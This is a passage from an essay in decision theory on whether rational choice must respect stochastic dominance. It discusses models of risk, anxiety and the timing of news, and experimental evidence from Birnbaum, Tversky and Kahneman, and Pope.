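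Their model doesn't help the translator either, because her uncertain fee ranks higher under any utility function that rises with money. In this model, a sure option can make someone more cautious, but never willing to pay for certainty itself. Honda and Sun (2024) propose another model in which attitudes to risk depend on context, and identify versions of it that respect stochastic dominance.

### Costs that fade as the risk shrinks

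The proof about gambling relies on a jump in value at certainty. Diecidue and colleagues find the jump psychologically plausible, since even a tiny risk can trigger new emotions. But the loss in value from risk might instead shrink to zero as the risk does, and one might hope that this would prevent the violations.

It depends on how the cost fades. Suppose someone has a sum for certain and can exchange it for a lottery that gives her the same sum plus a chance q of something worth d more. Let the risk cost her k·q(1 − q)·d, which is zero if the improvement is impossible or certain and largest at even odds. Her net gain from the exchange is

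qd − k·q(1 − q)·d = qd × [1 − k(1 − q)].

If k is 1 or less, the bracket is positive for every q above zero, and she accepts. If k is greater than 1, the bracket is negative whenever q is below 1 − 1/k, and she refuses a chance that could only benefit her. With k = 2, for example, she refuses a free 10 per cent chance of £100, because its average payment is £10 and its cost is £18.

The cost disappears as q approaches zero, but so does the benefit. At small chances both are roughly proportional to q, so halving the chance halves both of them and leaves the comparison the same. Dominance is safe only if the cost stays below the benefit all the way down. Other formulas for the cost give different results, with c, k and m as positive constants:

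| Cost of the risk | When she refuses the free chance |
|---|---|
| Fixed: c | If q is below c/d |
| Proportional to the standard deviation: c·d·√(q(1 − q)) | If q is below c²/(1 + c²) |
| k·d·q(1 − q) | If q is below 1 − 1/k, which requires k above 1 |
| m·d·q²(1 − q)² | Never, if m is 5 or less |

The second formula may be surprising, because investors often measure risk by the standard deviation. A penalty proportional to the standard deviation shrinks with the risk, but however low c is, it violates dominance for some small chance. The last formula causes no such violation for someone whose worry shrinks faster than the chance does. Whether worry behaves that way is a psychological question, and there is reason to doubt it, since some people lie awake over a one-in-a-thousand risk.

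The third formula describes the disappointed woman who turned down a free ticket. For a prize of d with chance q, her expected disappointment is 1.09·q(1 − q)·d, so her k is 1.09 and she refuses any free ticket with less than about an 8.3 per cent chance of winning. If her k were lowered to 1, she would no longer refuse free tickets, but she would also lose the preferences that the disappointment was supposed to explain. In Allais's problem with the urn of 100 balls, where her utility equals the prize, she has Allais's preferences only if k is between about 1.08 and 1.11.

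For someone who enjoys risk, k is negative, and dominance fails at high probabilities rather than low ones. If k = −2, a 90 per cent chance of the improvement is worth 0.9d + 0.18d = 1.08d. A certain improvement is worth only d, so she would prefer to take a 10 per cent risk of missing it.

### Loss aversion

The same condition limits Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin's 2006 theory of loss aversion, which adds utility from consumption to utility from gains and losses relative to a reference point. *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (2020) considers the theory suitable for choices with an uncertain status quo because, unlike prospect theory, it is well defined when the reference point is itself a gamble.

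In one version of the theory, the reference point is the lottery the person has chosen. She compares the prize she gets with every prize she might have got. Let η be the weight of the resulting feelings of gain and loss relative to consumption, and λ be how many times more strongly she feels a loss than an equal gain. In the lottery with a chance q of something better by d, two comparisons matter.

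- She wins and compares this with not winning. The comparison has weight q(1 − q) and adds ηd.
- She doesn't win and compares this with winning. The comparison has the same weight and subtracts ηλd.

Together they lower her utility by η(λ − 1)·q(1 − q)·d. This is the fading cost with k = η(λ − 1), so she obeys dominance only if η(λ − 1) is at most 1. If the feelings count as much as consumption (η = 1), λ can be at most 2 for her to obey it.

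This is a tight limit. When she unexpectedly gains or loses a sure £1, the total effect on her is 1 + η for the gain and 1 + ηλ for the loss. If the loss has twice the total effect of the gain, then η(λ − 1) equals 1 + η, which is always more than 1. Under this version of the theory, anyone that averse to losses will refuse some free lottery tickets.

When k is 1 or less, the theory is a special case of one that has already come up. For any number of prizes, its value is what Buchak's formula gives with

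r(p) = (1 − k)p + kp².

If k is 1, r(p) is p², and the loss-averse person chooses like Buchak's Rhoda. If k is more than 1, r(p) is negative for small p, which Buchak rules out by requiring r to rise with p. So a loss-averse person who respects dominance chooses like someone who is cautious in Buchak's sense, though for a different psychological reason.

The formula would even have the patient take the treatment if k were high enough, above about 2.86 with blindness worth 20 and loss of balance 22. But suppose his k is 3, and he is certain to go blind unless he has a free, painless operation with a 60 per cent chance of saving his sight. By the same formula he should refuse, because the possible disappointment outweighs the chance of a cure. Nothing in Pope and Selten's description suggests that he would. He dreaded two particular fates and a long wait, which a general coefficient for loss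 aversion represents badly. This supports Pope and Selten's advice to work out what matters in each case before choosing a formula.

### When the news arrives

None of these formulas includes the date on which the person learns the result. David Kreps and Evan Porteus added it in 1978 with their theory of temporal lotteries, in which every uncertainty is resolved on a particular date. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (Ke and Zhang, 2026) describes the method for two periods. For each possible outcome in the first period, the person calculates the expected utility of the second. She combines this with the first-period outcome, not necessarily by adding, and only then averages over the possible first-period outcomes.

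The value of a gamble can depend on when a person learns the result, because the timing determines whether she applies a formula before or after averaging. Suppose a certain prize of £x is worth x²/100. If she will hear the result early, she applies the formula to each prize and then averages the values. If she will hear it late, she averages the prizes first and applies the formula to that average. A coin toss for £100 or nothing is then worth 50 with early news and 25 with late news. If the formula used a square root instead of a square, she would prefer late news. Pope and Selten give the example of someone whose family carries a deadly hereditary disease, who might refuse a genetic test even if someone paid her to take it.

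When two options have the same resolution time, this person obeys stochastic dominance, because raising any prize raises her average whether she squares before or after averaging. She may violate it when the times differ. A late toss for £120 or £20 pays £20 more than the early one whichever way the coin lands, but it is worth less to her, at 49. Anyone who would pay for early news will violate dominance in some choice like this, as in the example of the two ventures.

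Pope and Selten argue that Kreps and Porteus let timing matter in an unreasonable way. Their argument uses two properties. The first, the *modified expectation property*, holds if the value of a choice is the probability-weighted average of values z(x, τ), each attached to an outcome x and a resolution time τ. The second, the *limit property*, requires that as one outcome becomes almost certain, the value of the choice approaches the value of having that outcome for certain, whatever the resolution time. If the chance of any other result is one in 10¹⁰⁰, it should hardly matter when the person receives confirmation.

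They prove that the two properties together make timing irrelevant.

1. Take a risky choice with resolution time τ, and let x be one of its possible outcomes. Mix it with x, giving x the weight 1 − ε and the original choice the weight ε.
2. By the modified expectation property, the mixture is worth (1 − ε)·z(x, τ) plus ε times the value of the original choice. As ε shrinks to zero, this approaches z(x, τ).
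3. By the limit property, it must also approach the value of x for certain, z(x, 0).
4. So z(x, τ) = z(x, 0) for every outcome and every resolution time, and the date has no effect on the value of any choice.

Pope and Selten use the same method as Diecidue and colleagues, but with continuity in place of dominance. Since timing plainly matters to people, one of the two properties must be dropped, and Pope and Selten would drop the modified expectation property.

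The proof is sound, but it doesn't seem to apply to Kreps and Porteus's model. In the example with squares, a chance q of £100, and otherwise nothing, is worth 100q with early news and 100q² with late news. At q = 0.99 these values are 99 and 98.01, and as q approaches 1 both approach 100, the value of £100 for certain. So the limit property holds, and timing still matters. The modified expectation property fails, because 100q² is not a probability-weighted average. Pope and Selten say that this property follows from Kreps and Porteus's substitution axiom and the standard axioms alongside it. But the substitution axiom covers only comparisons between choices that share a resolution time. Squaring the averages doesn't change their order, so the person still ranks late lotteries among themselves by an expected utility, as the axiom guarantees, even though no single averaging formula covers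 both dates.

The theorem does pose a problem for a defender of dominance who writes only the date into each outcome, as in "gain £50,000, having known since time 1". In the example of the two ventures, early news was worth £2,000 to the woman if her venture succeeded. If that figure depends only on the outcome and the date, she must value early news at almost £2,000 even when the chance of failure is one in 10¹⁰⁰, which is absurd because she could safely arrange her loan without waiting for confirmation. The description of each outcome must therefore include the odds as well as the date, and the value of early news must fall as success becomes more certain.

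Pope and Selten list the ability to commit fully to a job or to repaying a loan as a benefit of certainty, and they write that such benefits are absent when the good outcome is less than certain. Taken literally, this means the benefits appear suddenly at certainty, which the limit property rules out. But banks lend to people who might die before repaying. A commitment probably keeps most of its value when the risk is very small, so the limit property looks right and the remark about absent benefits looks too strong.

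Their complaint that the weights in the substitution axiom have no resolution time is weaker, because it can be answered with a secret coin toss. Kreps and Porteus wrote that their theory combines uncertainties only if they resolve at the same time. The secret toss meets that condition if the person learns its result together with the prize.

### Plans that cover several years

Economists who study saving and share prices often use recursive models, which build on Kreps and Porteus's theory. These models are attractive because they separate a person's attitude to risk from her willingness to shift spending between years. Some recursive models violate a form of dominance for reasons that have little to do with hope or fear.

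In a simplified model, a woman compares two plans for spending over two years, with amounts in thousands of pounds. Good and bad luck are equally likely, and she will learn next year which it is.

| | This year | Next year, bad luck | Next year, good luck | Total, bad luck | Total, good luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 9 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 18 |
| Plan B | 1 | 9 | 16 | 10 | 17 |

When there is no risk, she cares only about the total, so plan A is as good as plan B if her luck is bad and better if it is good. To allow for risk, she replaces next year's two possible amounts with their geometric mean, the square root of their product. Plan A is then worth 9 + 3 = 12 and plan B is worth 1 + 12 = 13, so she chooses plan B even though plan A dominates it.

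The geometric mean penalises a risk heavily when the amounts are small, and plan A leaves little for next year because she spends so much this year. The formula measures the risk against next year's spending alone, although she cares about both years together. The violation is therefore a by-product of the mathematics rather than a sign that she values peace of mind, and it is not evidence that reasonable people reject dominance.

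In *On Monotone Recursive Preferences*, Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand (2017) identified the recursive preferences over an infinite future that avoid this kind of failure. The class includes Uzawa–Epstein and risk-sensitive preferences but excludes several of the models that Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin proposed in 1989 and Philippe Weil in 1990. *A Robust Approach to Risk Aversion* (2014) similarly shows that, within Kreps and Porteus's theory, only Uzawa and risk-sensitive preferences respect stochastic dominance if preferences are stationary, meaning roughly that they stay the same from one date to the next.

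Risk-sensitive preferences succeed because adding a fixed sum to every prize raises the average they use by the same sum. The woman therefore gets the same result whether she adds this year's spending before or after averaging. She is in effect comparing 10 or 18 with 10 or 17, so she chooses plan A.

Such preferences can still include a taste for early news. *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (2023) finds that multiplier preferences are the only family in Kreps and Porteus's theory that combines this taste with dominance and a strong dislike of correlated risks. The form of dominance in these results applies to plans with the same timetable of news.

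### Expected utility over emotions

In 2001 Andrew Caplin and John Leahy put anxiety and hope directly into a model while keeping expected utility. Pope and Selten, who describe a simplified version, consider the model an important contribution and close in spirit to SKAT.

The model has two periods and two layers. In the first layer, a rule that Pope and Selten call the generating function turns the odds the person faces into an emotional state for the first period, m₁. Her emotional state in the second period, m₂(x), depends only on the outcome x. In the second layer, she chooses the option with the highest expected utility over these pairs of states:

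U = u₁(m₁) + Σ p(x)·u₂(m₂(x)).

Since m₁ can depend on the probabilities in any way, the model doesn't guarantee dominance on the narrow description. If every risk makes the person equally anxious, risk lowers her utility by a fixed amount, and she prefers £100 to the lottery that pays £100 or £101. If her anxiety has the fading form, she obeys dominance in choices like the free ticket as long as k is at most 1. But on the description that includes her emotions, she maximises expected utility, so she never chooses a dominated option. Caplin and Leahy's model is a mathematical version of the middle position.

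Pope and Selten make three criticisms of Caplin and Leahy's model. One is that it requires preferences over every lottery between pairs of emotional states, although almost none of these lotteries could arise. No real choice could offer an even chance of "calm, then blind" and "terrified, then healthy". Savage's theory has the same problem because it requires preferences over impossible acts. In both cases, the problem casts doubt on the derivation of the formula more than on the formula itself.

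They also object to the use of the substitution axiom, but they concede that the example of the patient does not work against Caplin and Leahy, who apply the axiom to emotional states and not directly to lotteries over health. The patient can take the treatment and satisfy every axiom in the model, because the treatment changes how he feels during the wait. Their remaining objection is to weights without a resolution time.

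Pope and Selten last criticize the division into layers in Caplin and Leahy's account, where emotions arise automatically and a perfectly rational agent then chooses among them. They find such a sharp contrast implausible because people judge and reconsider their feelings while they deliberate. This seems right as psychology, but a model for advising someone can still use the division, just as a doctor can ask a patient how he expects to feel before discussing what he should do.

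The assumption that the two periods' utilities add up is more doubtful. Caplin and Leahy derive it from an axiom that the person cares only about the odds of each emotional state in each period, and not about how the states go together. Suppose each period can be good or bad, and consider two lotteries:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery G | Good, then bad | Bad, then good |
| Lottery H | Good, then good | Bad, then bad |

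Both lotteries give an even chance of a good first period and an even chance of a good second period, so the axiom requires indifference between them. But someone might reasonably prefer G, which guarantees one good period, as Peter Fishburn, whose axioms Caplin and Leahy adopt, pointed out. The model also leaves out some of what Pope counts as a secondary satisfaction. Because m₂ depends only on the outcome, a winner is no more elated after a one-in-a-million chance than after an even one.

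Caplin and Leahy's approach offers a check on what a modeller can add to an outcome. They treat an emotional state as a list of intensities that one could, in principle, measure physiologically. If a doctor could measure how anxious other patients were while they waited under each set of odds, he could estimate the dread before anyone chose, and nobody could adjust the estimate afterwards to excuse a bad choice.

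## Whether dominance persuades only when stated in the abstract

Most people agree with the dominance principle as soon as they read it. Pope thinks this is because reading that one option is at least as good as another however things turn out makes them think about the outcome, and hardly at all about the months before it. She calls this a focusing bias, and blames it both for decision models that omit secondary satisfactions and for the presumption that violating stochastic dominance is irrational.

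If she is right, people who consider a concrete case in detail should sometimes knowingly choose a dominated option and be able to explain why. Defenders of the principle say such choices are mistakes, and that people would follow the principle if they noticed that it applied. Each explanation seems right about some experiments, so a critic of dominance needs to know which experiments resemble the patient's case.

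### What letters and sums of money leave out

Textbooks usually state decision rules with letters, and experimenters usually test them with sums of money, which describe outcomes narrowly. For example, describing the translator's outcome as "£9,500" leaves out the office lease she could sign because she knew her fee in advance.

Letters can also mislead, though less obviously, since X can stand for "blind, after four years of Braille lessons" as easily as for £50. A reader who sees X in two rows of a table will assume that it is equally good in both. If the table uses X for blindness in each row, the reader has already accepted, without any argument, that the patient's fears and preparations make no difference.

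Pope and Selten find the same assumption in expected utility theory, which does not distinguish between an outcome and the prospect of getting that outcome for certain. The utility of £100 as one prize in a lottery is therefore the same as the utility of a sure £100. Pope and Selten think this hides severe restrictions on how one can interpret the theory. (The model of gambling by Diecidue and colleagues separates the two values, and it violates dominance as a result.)

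In 1991 Pope published *The delusion of certainty in Savage's sure-thing principle*. The phrase "delusion of certainty" fits anyone who reasons like Savage's businessman, who decided to buy a property because he would buy it whichever party won the election. Such a person imagines knowing that one thing will happen, then imagines knowing that the other will. She is certain in both imagined cases, but she is actually uncertain and will be for some time. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman give the main opposing argument, also made by Samuelson, that only one state will actually occur.

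A woman has a job offer from a firm that will tell her in three months whether she will work in Leeds or Bristol. The new job would be worth £3,000 more to her than her present one in Leeds and £1,000 more in Bristol, so accepting seems to dominate. But if she accepts, she can't rent a flat or choose a school for her son until she hears, which would cost her the equivalent of £2,000. The new job is then worth £1,000 more than her present one in Leeds but £1,000 less in Bristol, so accepting no longer dominates.

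She would have made a poor decision by imagining each city in turn and forgetting the three months. However, the second pair of figures also treats the two cities separately. She can subtract the same loss from each for the wait. The example supports Pope's warning about how people fill in the table, and a defender of dominance who favours full descriptions can accept it.

### Savage's second thoughts

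Savage's change of mind about Allais's questions is the best-known case of someone revising a choice after seeing it in a more abstract form. He first chose the certain sum in one question and the riskier gamble in the other, a combination the sure-thing principle forbids. He then rewrote the gambles as a table of a hundred numbered tickets and saw that the two options in each question paid the same on most tickets. He reversed his second choice and concluded that he had corrected an error.

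Tversky and Kahneman trace the idea of *framing*, the way a person conceives of a choice and its parts, to this exercise and a similar one by Raiffa. They agree that it works, because people follow the sure-thing principle when they can easily see how it applies. But one of their own experiments gives a reason to be suspicious of such improvements. They asked the same people, three times over, to choose between a likelier prize of $30 and a less likely prize of $45:

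| How the choice was described | $30 option | $45 option | Chose $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure prize | Certain | 80% chance | 78% |
| Single draw | 25% chance | 20% chance | 42% |
| Two stages | Certain, if the game reaches stage two | 80% chance, if the game reaches stage two | 74% |

The two-stage game had a 75 per cent chance of ending at the first stage with no prize, and players had to choose before it began, so it offered the same odds as the single draw. But players ignored the first stage and chose much as they did when the $30 was certain. Tversky and Kahneman call this the *pseudo-certainty effect*. They also found it among 72 physicians. When the physicians read that a treatment gave a 25 per cent chance of living another 18 years, 32 per cent preferred it to a riskier one that offered more years. When they read that the tumour had a 25 per cent chance of being treatable, and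 that the same treatment made survival certain if it was, 68 per cent preferred it.

The two-stage description makes people's choices fit the sure-thing principle by making a risky prize look safe. This is very close to a delusion of certainty in Pope's sense. People who change their minds after seeing a new description may therefore not always have learned something.

Savage's ticket table has the opposite effect, making a safe prize look less special. In the version of Allais's problem with prizes of $2400 and $2500, the certain option appears as three separate cells containing the same amount, and a reader has to compare them to notice that the option carries no risk. The table helped Savage if the word "certain" alone had swayed him, but if he had wanted the security of a guaranteed sum, as Pope and Selten suggest, it hid his reason and his first answers may have been right.

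Savage judged that he had made an error, and he knew his own reasons better than anyone else. But he had just written a theory that left no room for a benefit of certainty beyond the listed outcomes, so he was perhaps less likely than others to notice one. In any case, neither pair of answers violates dominance.

### Choices in which people miss the dominance

Tversky and Kahneman tested dominance with two lotteries that depended on the colour of a marble. Minus signs mark losses.

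| | White (90%) | Red (6%) | Green (1%) | Blue (1%) | Yellow (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $45 | $30 | −$15 | −$15 |
| B | $0 | $45 | $45 | −$10 | −$15 |

B is never worse than A and is better on green and blue. All 88 people who saw this version chose B.

Tversky and Kahneman then combined the colours that paid the same amount within a lottery. This left the odds and prizes as they were, but the lotteries now looked like this:

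| | White | Red | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (same as A) | 90%: $0 | 6%: $45 | 1%: $30 | 3%: −$15 |
| D (same as B) | 90%: $0 | 7%: $45 | 1%: −$10 | 2%: −$15 |

Of the 124 people who saw this version, 58 per cent chose C, the dominated lottery. C has two winning colours and one losing colour, while D has the reverse. C also wins on green, where D loses. The participants had some reason to be careful, because one in ten, selected at random, would play for real money.

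Tversky and Kahneman conclude that people always obey dominance when they can see it and often violate it when they can't. They compare the effect to an optical illusion in which the shorter of two lines looks longer. Paying someone to look harder won't help much unless she can also measure the lines. Similarly, they argue, money makes people concentrate, which prevents careless errors but doesn't correct misperceptions. People can't rely on learning from experience either, because results often come late and many important decisions occur only once. So even when the stakes are high and the wait is long, a person who chooses a dominated option may not have a good reason.

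The psychologist Michael Birnbaum produces this illusion by altering a gamble that offers a 90 per cent chance of £96 and a 10 per cent chance of £12. He makes a better version by raising the prize to £14 for half of the £12 chance, and a worse version by lowering the prize to £90 for a small part of the £96 chance.

| | Poor prizes | Good prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Improved gamble | 5%: £12; 5%: £14 | 90%: £96 |
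| Worsened gamble | 10%: £12 | 5%: £90; 85%: £96 |

In earlier work by Birnbaum, more than 70 per cent of participants preferred the worsened gamble. The mistake is easier to see with twenty numbered tickets:

| Ticket | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved gamble | £12 | £14 | £96 | £96 |
| Worsened gamble | £12 | £12 | £90 | £96 |

Birnbaum proposes that people give a weight to each branch of a gamble, and that splitting a branch in two increases its total weight. Splitting a good prize therefore makes a gamble look better, and splitting a poor prize makes it look worse. Theories like Quiggin's give a gamble the same value however one divides its branches, which keeps them consistent with dominance but prevents them from explaining what Birnbaum's participants did.

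### Can people learn to see it?

In *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025) tried to teach people to avoid violating stochastic dominance. They call the project a quasi-adversarial collaboration. It began in 2010, when they disagreed about whether this would be easy to teach, and some of them expected it would be.

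In their first experiment, 1,309 people recruited online chose between lotteries like these. When the display combined equal prizes, 68 per cent chose the worse gamble in one problem and 71 per cent in a similar one. Just 18 per cent did so when the display listed corresponding tickets separately.

Participants who had seen the combined display then received training in which they had to switch between the two displays at least six times and compare the gambles ticket by ticket. Afterwards, 24 per cent of them changed from the worse gamble to the better one, but 13 per cent changed the other way, so the proportion choosing the worse gamble fell by only 11 percentage points.

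The second experiment, with 1,998 people, tested several explanations for this. Practice alone made no difference. In a control group that waited 20 seconds instead of receiving training, the rate was 65 per cent before the wait and 66 per cent after. With training, it fell from 70 to 59 per cent. People who made no choice before the training did not do significantly better, so reluctance to change a first answer does not explain the result either.

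Carelessness doesn't explain it. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues gave people the same problem twice and used what they call a true and error model to separate settled preferences from slips. Suppose a proportion p of people really prefer the worse gamble, and everyone has a chance e of picking the option she doesn't prefer. The proportion who choose the worse gamble both times is then

p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e².

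In the untrained group, an estimated 72.4 per cent of people truly preferred the dominated option, with an error rate of 13.7 per cent. At those rates, about 54 per cent should choose the dominated option twice, compared with only about 2 per cent if nobody truly preferred it. Training lowered the estimated share who preferred it to 62.9 per cent.

In this model, a "true" preference is only a stable one. Someone who misreads a table the same way both times counts as truly preferring the worse gamble, so the model can rule out occasional slips but can't tell a repeated misunderstanding from a real preference.

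To find out whether people violated dominance knowingly, the researchers asked 395 participants which gamble they preferred and which was "more likely to yield a better outcome". If people had other reasons for preferring the worse gamble, many should have said that the other one was more likely to do better, but hardly any did. Both before and after training, 92 per cent of participants chose the gamble they also judged more likely to do better. The largest group, 196 people, favoured the worse gamble in all four answers.

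This is good evidence of misunderstanding, though the second question was not ideal. To help people tell the second question apart from the first, the researchers included another pair of gambles, in which one paid more on a greater number of tickets but the other had a higher average payment. Only 51 per cent identified the gamble that was likelier to do better, and the figure fell to 39 per cent after training. Some people probably took the question to mean "which is better overall?", and anyone who reads it that way will name the gamble she prefers, whatever her reason. Asking whether the worse gamble paid more on any ticket would have been clearer.

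Another group of 401 people had the option of saying they were indifferent between the gambles. Only 17 chose it at first, although the worse gamble paid just 40p less on average. When the researchers showed this group two displays of the same gamble, two-thirds preferred one to the other. It is hard to think of a concern about hope, fear or planning that would justify this preference.

Education seems to help people choose the better gamble. In Birnbaum's earlier studies, about 70 per cent of people whose education ended with high school chose the worse gamble, compared with 60 per cent of those with a bachelor's degree and 50 per cent of those with a doctorate. The figure was 42 per cent among people with doctorates who had also read an article or book about decision making. One would expect this pattern if choosing the worse gamble is a mistake that knowledge helps people avoid.

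### When people price options one at a time

People can also overlook dominance when they never see the options side by side. In *Violations of Dominance in Pricing Judgments*, by Mellers, Weiss and Birnbaum (1992), participants often put a higher price on a gamble that paid either a positive amount or nothing than on a gamble that dominated it. Mellers and colleagues later described this violation as occurring when both gambles offered the same large chance of winning the main prize.

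Here too a mistake seems likely. A person who prices one gamble today and another tomorrow has no table comparing them, and a better consolation prize should not make the wait or her planning harder.

In a more extreme pattern, which economists call the *uncertainty effect*, people value a lottery below its worst prize. Uri Gneezy, John List and George Wu reported it in 2006, and later researchers have disputed it. The pattern violates both expected utility theory and Buchak's theory when only the money counts, yet the translator behaved this way when she took the fixed fee.

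A low price alone would therefore not show whether anything had gone wrong, or what. Suppose a shopper would pay £25 for a £50 gift voucher but only £15 for a ticket that is equally likely to bring her a £50 voucher or a £100 one. She may have misread the offer and thought she could win nothing. She may suspect a trick, since shops don't usually sell vouchers this way. Or she may dislike lotteries so much that she would rather have the smaller voucher for certain. If she will learn the result in a few seconds, she can't say, as the translator could, that the uncertainty would disrupt her plans.

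### Choosing the dominated option on purpose

The experiments on hidden dominance use the kind of choice Pope complains about. A participant who might win £96 if picked has little to dread and nothing to plan. The experiments show that people accept dominance in abstract choices when they can see it, which Pope never denied. Supporting her claim would require evidence from people who see the dominance, understand it and still choose the other option.

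*Experimental Evidence for Attractions to Chance*, by Albers, Pope, Selten and others, comes a little closer. In the study, 36 business and economics students were offered various sums of money for certain. With each sum, they could also place a roulette bet of whatever size they chose, winning that amount on red and losing it on black. Almost all of them bet on some of the sums. The median bet was the whole sum at 10 marks, a fifth of it at 1,000 marks and nothing at 100,000 marks.

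The same students' estimates of what other lotteries were worth to them suggested that they were cautious about money. Albers and colleagues therefore think the students bet because they enjoyed the tension of not knowing. This is plausible, at least for small sums, but the bets did not violate dominance, since a student always ended up with more than the sure sum if red came up. A test of dominance would require a bet that can lose money but never gain any, like the roulette player's equal stakes on odd and even. The students also lost interest in betting as the sums grew, so the study gives little reason to think that enjoyment of risk would justify much in an important decision.

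Pope's own survey of 95 successful, highly educated people is much closer to what her argument needs. She gave them a hypothetical decision in which an agent chooses on behalf of others, whom economists call the agent's principals. Pope reports that over half of the academics in economics and other decision sciences chose a stochastically dominated act for the sake of their principals' secondary satisfactions. She describes the relation between the options as transparent. (The abstract says that they chose a "dominant" act. This must be a slip for "dominated", because choosing the dominant act would not be a violation.)

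Failure to notice the dominance can't easily explain this result. Judging by Birnbaum's figures, experts should be less likely than other people to choose a dominated option by mistake, and Pope's experts apparently chose one for a reason. The two researchers were probably studying different things.

However, the survey is weaker evidence against dominance than it looks. Its abstract doesn't give the number of decision scientists, and "over half" means more if there were 60 of them than if there were 15. It also doesn't describe the scenario. If the scenario dwelt on how much the principals would enjoy hoping for a good result, it may have led people to give that enjoyment too much weight and the result too little, just as an abstract table can lead people to overlook the wait.

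Answers are also harder to interpret when people are choosing for someone else. A financial adviser may buy lottery tickets for a client who enjoys them, even if she thinks he is foolish to want them. We can infer from her choice what she thinks an adviser should do, but not what she thinks a rational client would want.

We also can't conclude that the participants rejected the dominance principle. If the principals would gain enough from hoping, the act that the academics chose was not dominated on a full description of its outcomes, so someone who firmly believes in the principle could have given the same answer. We should be equally cautious about her finding that nobody clearly supported always following stochastic dominance. Someone who thinks the rule applies only when the outcomes include everything that matters would probably hesitate over "always", and someone whose answers were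 merely unclear would not count as a supporter either.

### What a survey can show about a norm

Even a perfectly designed survey could not settle whether people *ought* to follow dominance, because most people can be wrong about a rule of choice, just as they can about arithmetic. Around 70 per cent of participants in Birnbaum's problem chose the worse gamble, and nobody concludes that it was the rational choice.

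Opinions still matter, because the case for dominance rests partly on almost everyone finding it obvious. Tversky and Kahneman order the principles of choice by how much they appeal to people. A defender who relies on this appeal can't cite the 88 people who chose the better marble lottery and then ignore thoughtful people who object to the principle in another setting. If experts understand a case and still think the dominated option is better, a defender should explain why. The defender can often do this well by pointing out that the outcomes are incomplete, but in doing so concedes that the rule should not have been applied to the list of money prizes.

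The reasons people give are more informative than the number of people who give them. A participant who says "I preferred it because it had two good prizes" is confused, but one who says "my client would have months to look forward to it" has identified a possible benefit, which would deserve consideration even if no one else had thought of it.

### Telling hidden dominance from missing context

Hidden dominance and missing context can look alike, because in both cases a person changes her choice when someone describes the options differently. A distinction in Grüne-Yanoff's *Framing* (2016) helps to tell them apart. Two descriptions can be logically equivalent, meaning true in exactly the same circumstances, and still give a listener different information.

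He illustrates this with an experiment by Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie. The experimenter puts a full glass of water and an empty glass on a table, then asks the participant to pour half the water into the empty glass and put the "half-empty" glass at the edge of the table. Most people choose the glass that used to be full. Both glasses are now half-empty, but participants take the phrase as a clue to which one the experimenter means.

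Grüne-Yanoff argues that whether it is rational to respond to a new description depends on the information it conveys. By this standard, combining the marble colours gives no reason to change one's mind, because both versions contain the same odds and prizes. Anyone who chooses B in one version and C in the other has made a mistake. But a person may sensibly change her choice when the table adds the date on which each business venture would bring its news, because the old table left that fact out.

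The distinction is harder to apply when people read more into a description than it contains. In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people and one program has a certain result. When participants are told that the program will save 200 people, 72 per cent choose it over a risky alternative, but 22 per cent do when told that 400 people will die. Grüne-Yanoff notes that each version gives only half of the certain result, which participants may take as a hint about what to choose, and that the effect disappeared when researchers stated both halves. For dominance, the defender of full descriptions similarly advises writing out everything relevant before comparing the options.

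### A test for mistakes and considered reasons

An experiment could combine Birnbaum's methods with the kind of case that interests Pope. Suppose each participant will receive money in six months, and the amount depends on a coin toss. She can learn the result today or on the day of payment.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| News today | £500 | £300 |
| News in six months | £520 | £320 |

Waiting for the news dominates in money, and the payment arrives on the same day in both cases. The experimenters would proceed as follows.

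1. They show the participant the table and ask whether "news today" pays more on either side of the coin. This is the question that Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues could have asked.
2. She chooses, and writes down her reasons before anyone suggests any to her.
3. Other participants face the same choice with payment in ten minutes, so that the alternative to learning the result at once is a wait of ten minutes.
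4. The experimenters explain the argument for dominance and Pope's argument against it, and let the participant choose again. A week later they repeat the choice with another coin, which allows them to estimate how many answers are slips.
5. They ask her to compare fully described outcomes for each side of the coin. For heads, she compares receiving £500 after knowing about it for six months with receiving £520 after not knowing.

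The answers of people who choose "news today" would help to distinguish three explanations:

| | Mistake | A reason missing from the table | Rejection of dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees that waiting pays £20 more on both sides | Often not | Yes | Yes |
| Choice when payment is in ten minutes | Usually the same | Usually takes the extra £20 | Depends on her reason |
| Choice after hearing both arguments | Often changes | Usually stays the same | Usually stays the same |
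| Ranks her own option higher on at least one side, fully described | May be inconsistent | Yes | No |

The second choice needs cautious interpretation. Tversky and Kahneman showed both versions of the disease problem to the same people and discussed their conflicting answers with them. Many wanted to keep both answers but also wanted to be consistent, so people can keep a choice after discussion without having a reason they would defend. Savage's example shows that they can also give up a choice without being sure the new one is better. The written reasons and the shorter wait would help show which had happened.

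Only the last row of the table distinguishes a participant who has reasons besides the money from one who rejects the dominance principle. If she prefers £500 with six months' notice to £520 without it, whichever way the coin lands, "news today" dominates by her own standards. If, all things considered, she prefers the £520 and the £320 but still knowingly chooses "news today", she has rejected the principle.

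She might also say that she can't rank the outcomes one at a time, because she dislikes having both possibilities open for six months. The experimenters should allow this answer. Faria's view of hope would lead us to expect it, and a person who gave it would be objecting to the first step of the argument for dominance, which is to rank the outcomes in each column separately.

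## How an agent's other risks change what dominance recommends

A person can obey dominance in each of her choices and still end up with a dominated combination. This can happen when she faces several risks at once and evaluates each choice separately, which economists call *narrow bracketing*. Bracketing concerns which risks she considers together, not how fully she describes each outcome. The alternative is to take a wide view and apply dominance to her total result from everything she has at stake.

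### Two sensible choices that make a bad pair

Tversky and Kahneman published the standard example in 1981. People make two decisions at the same time:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000

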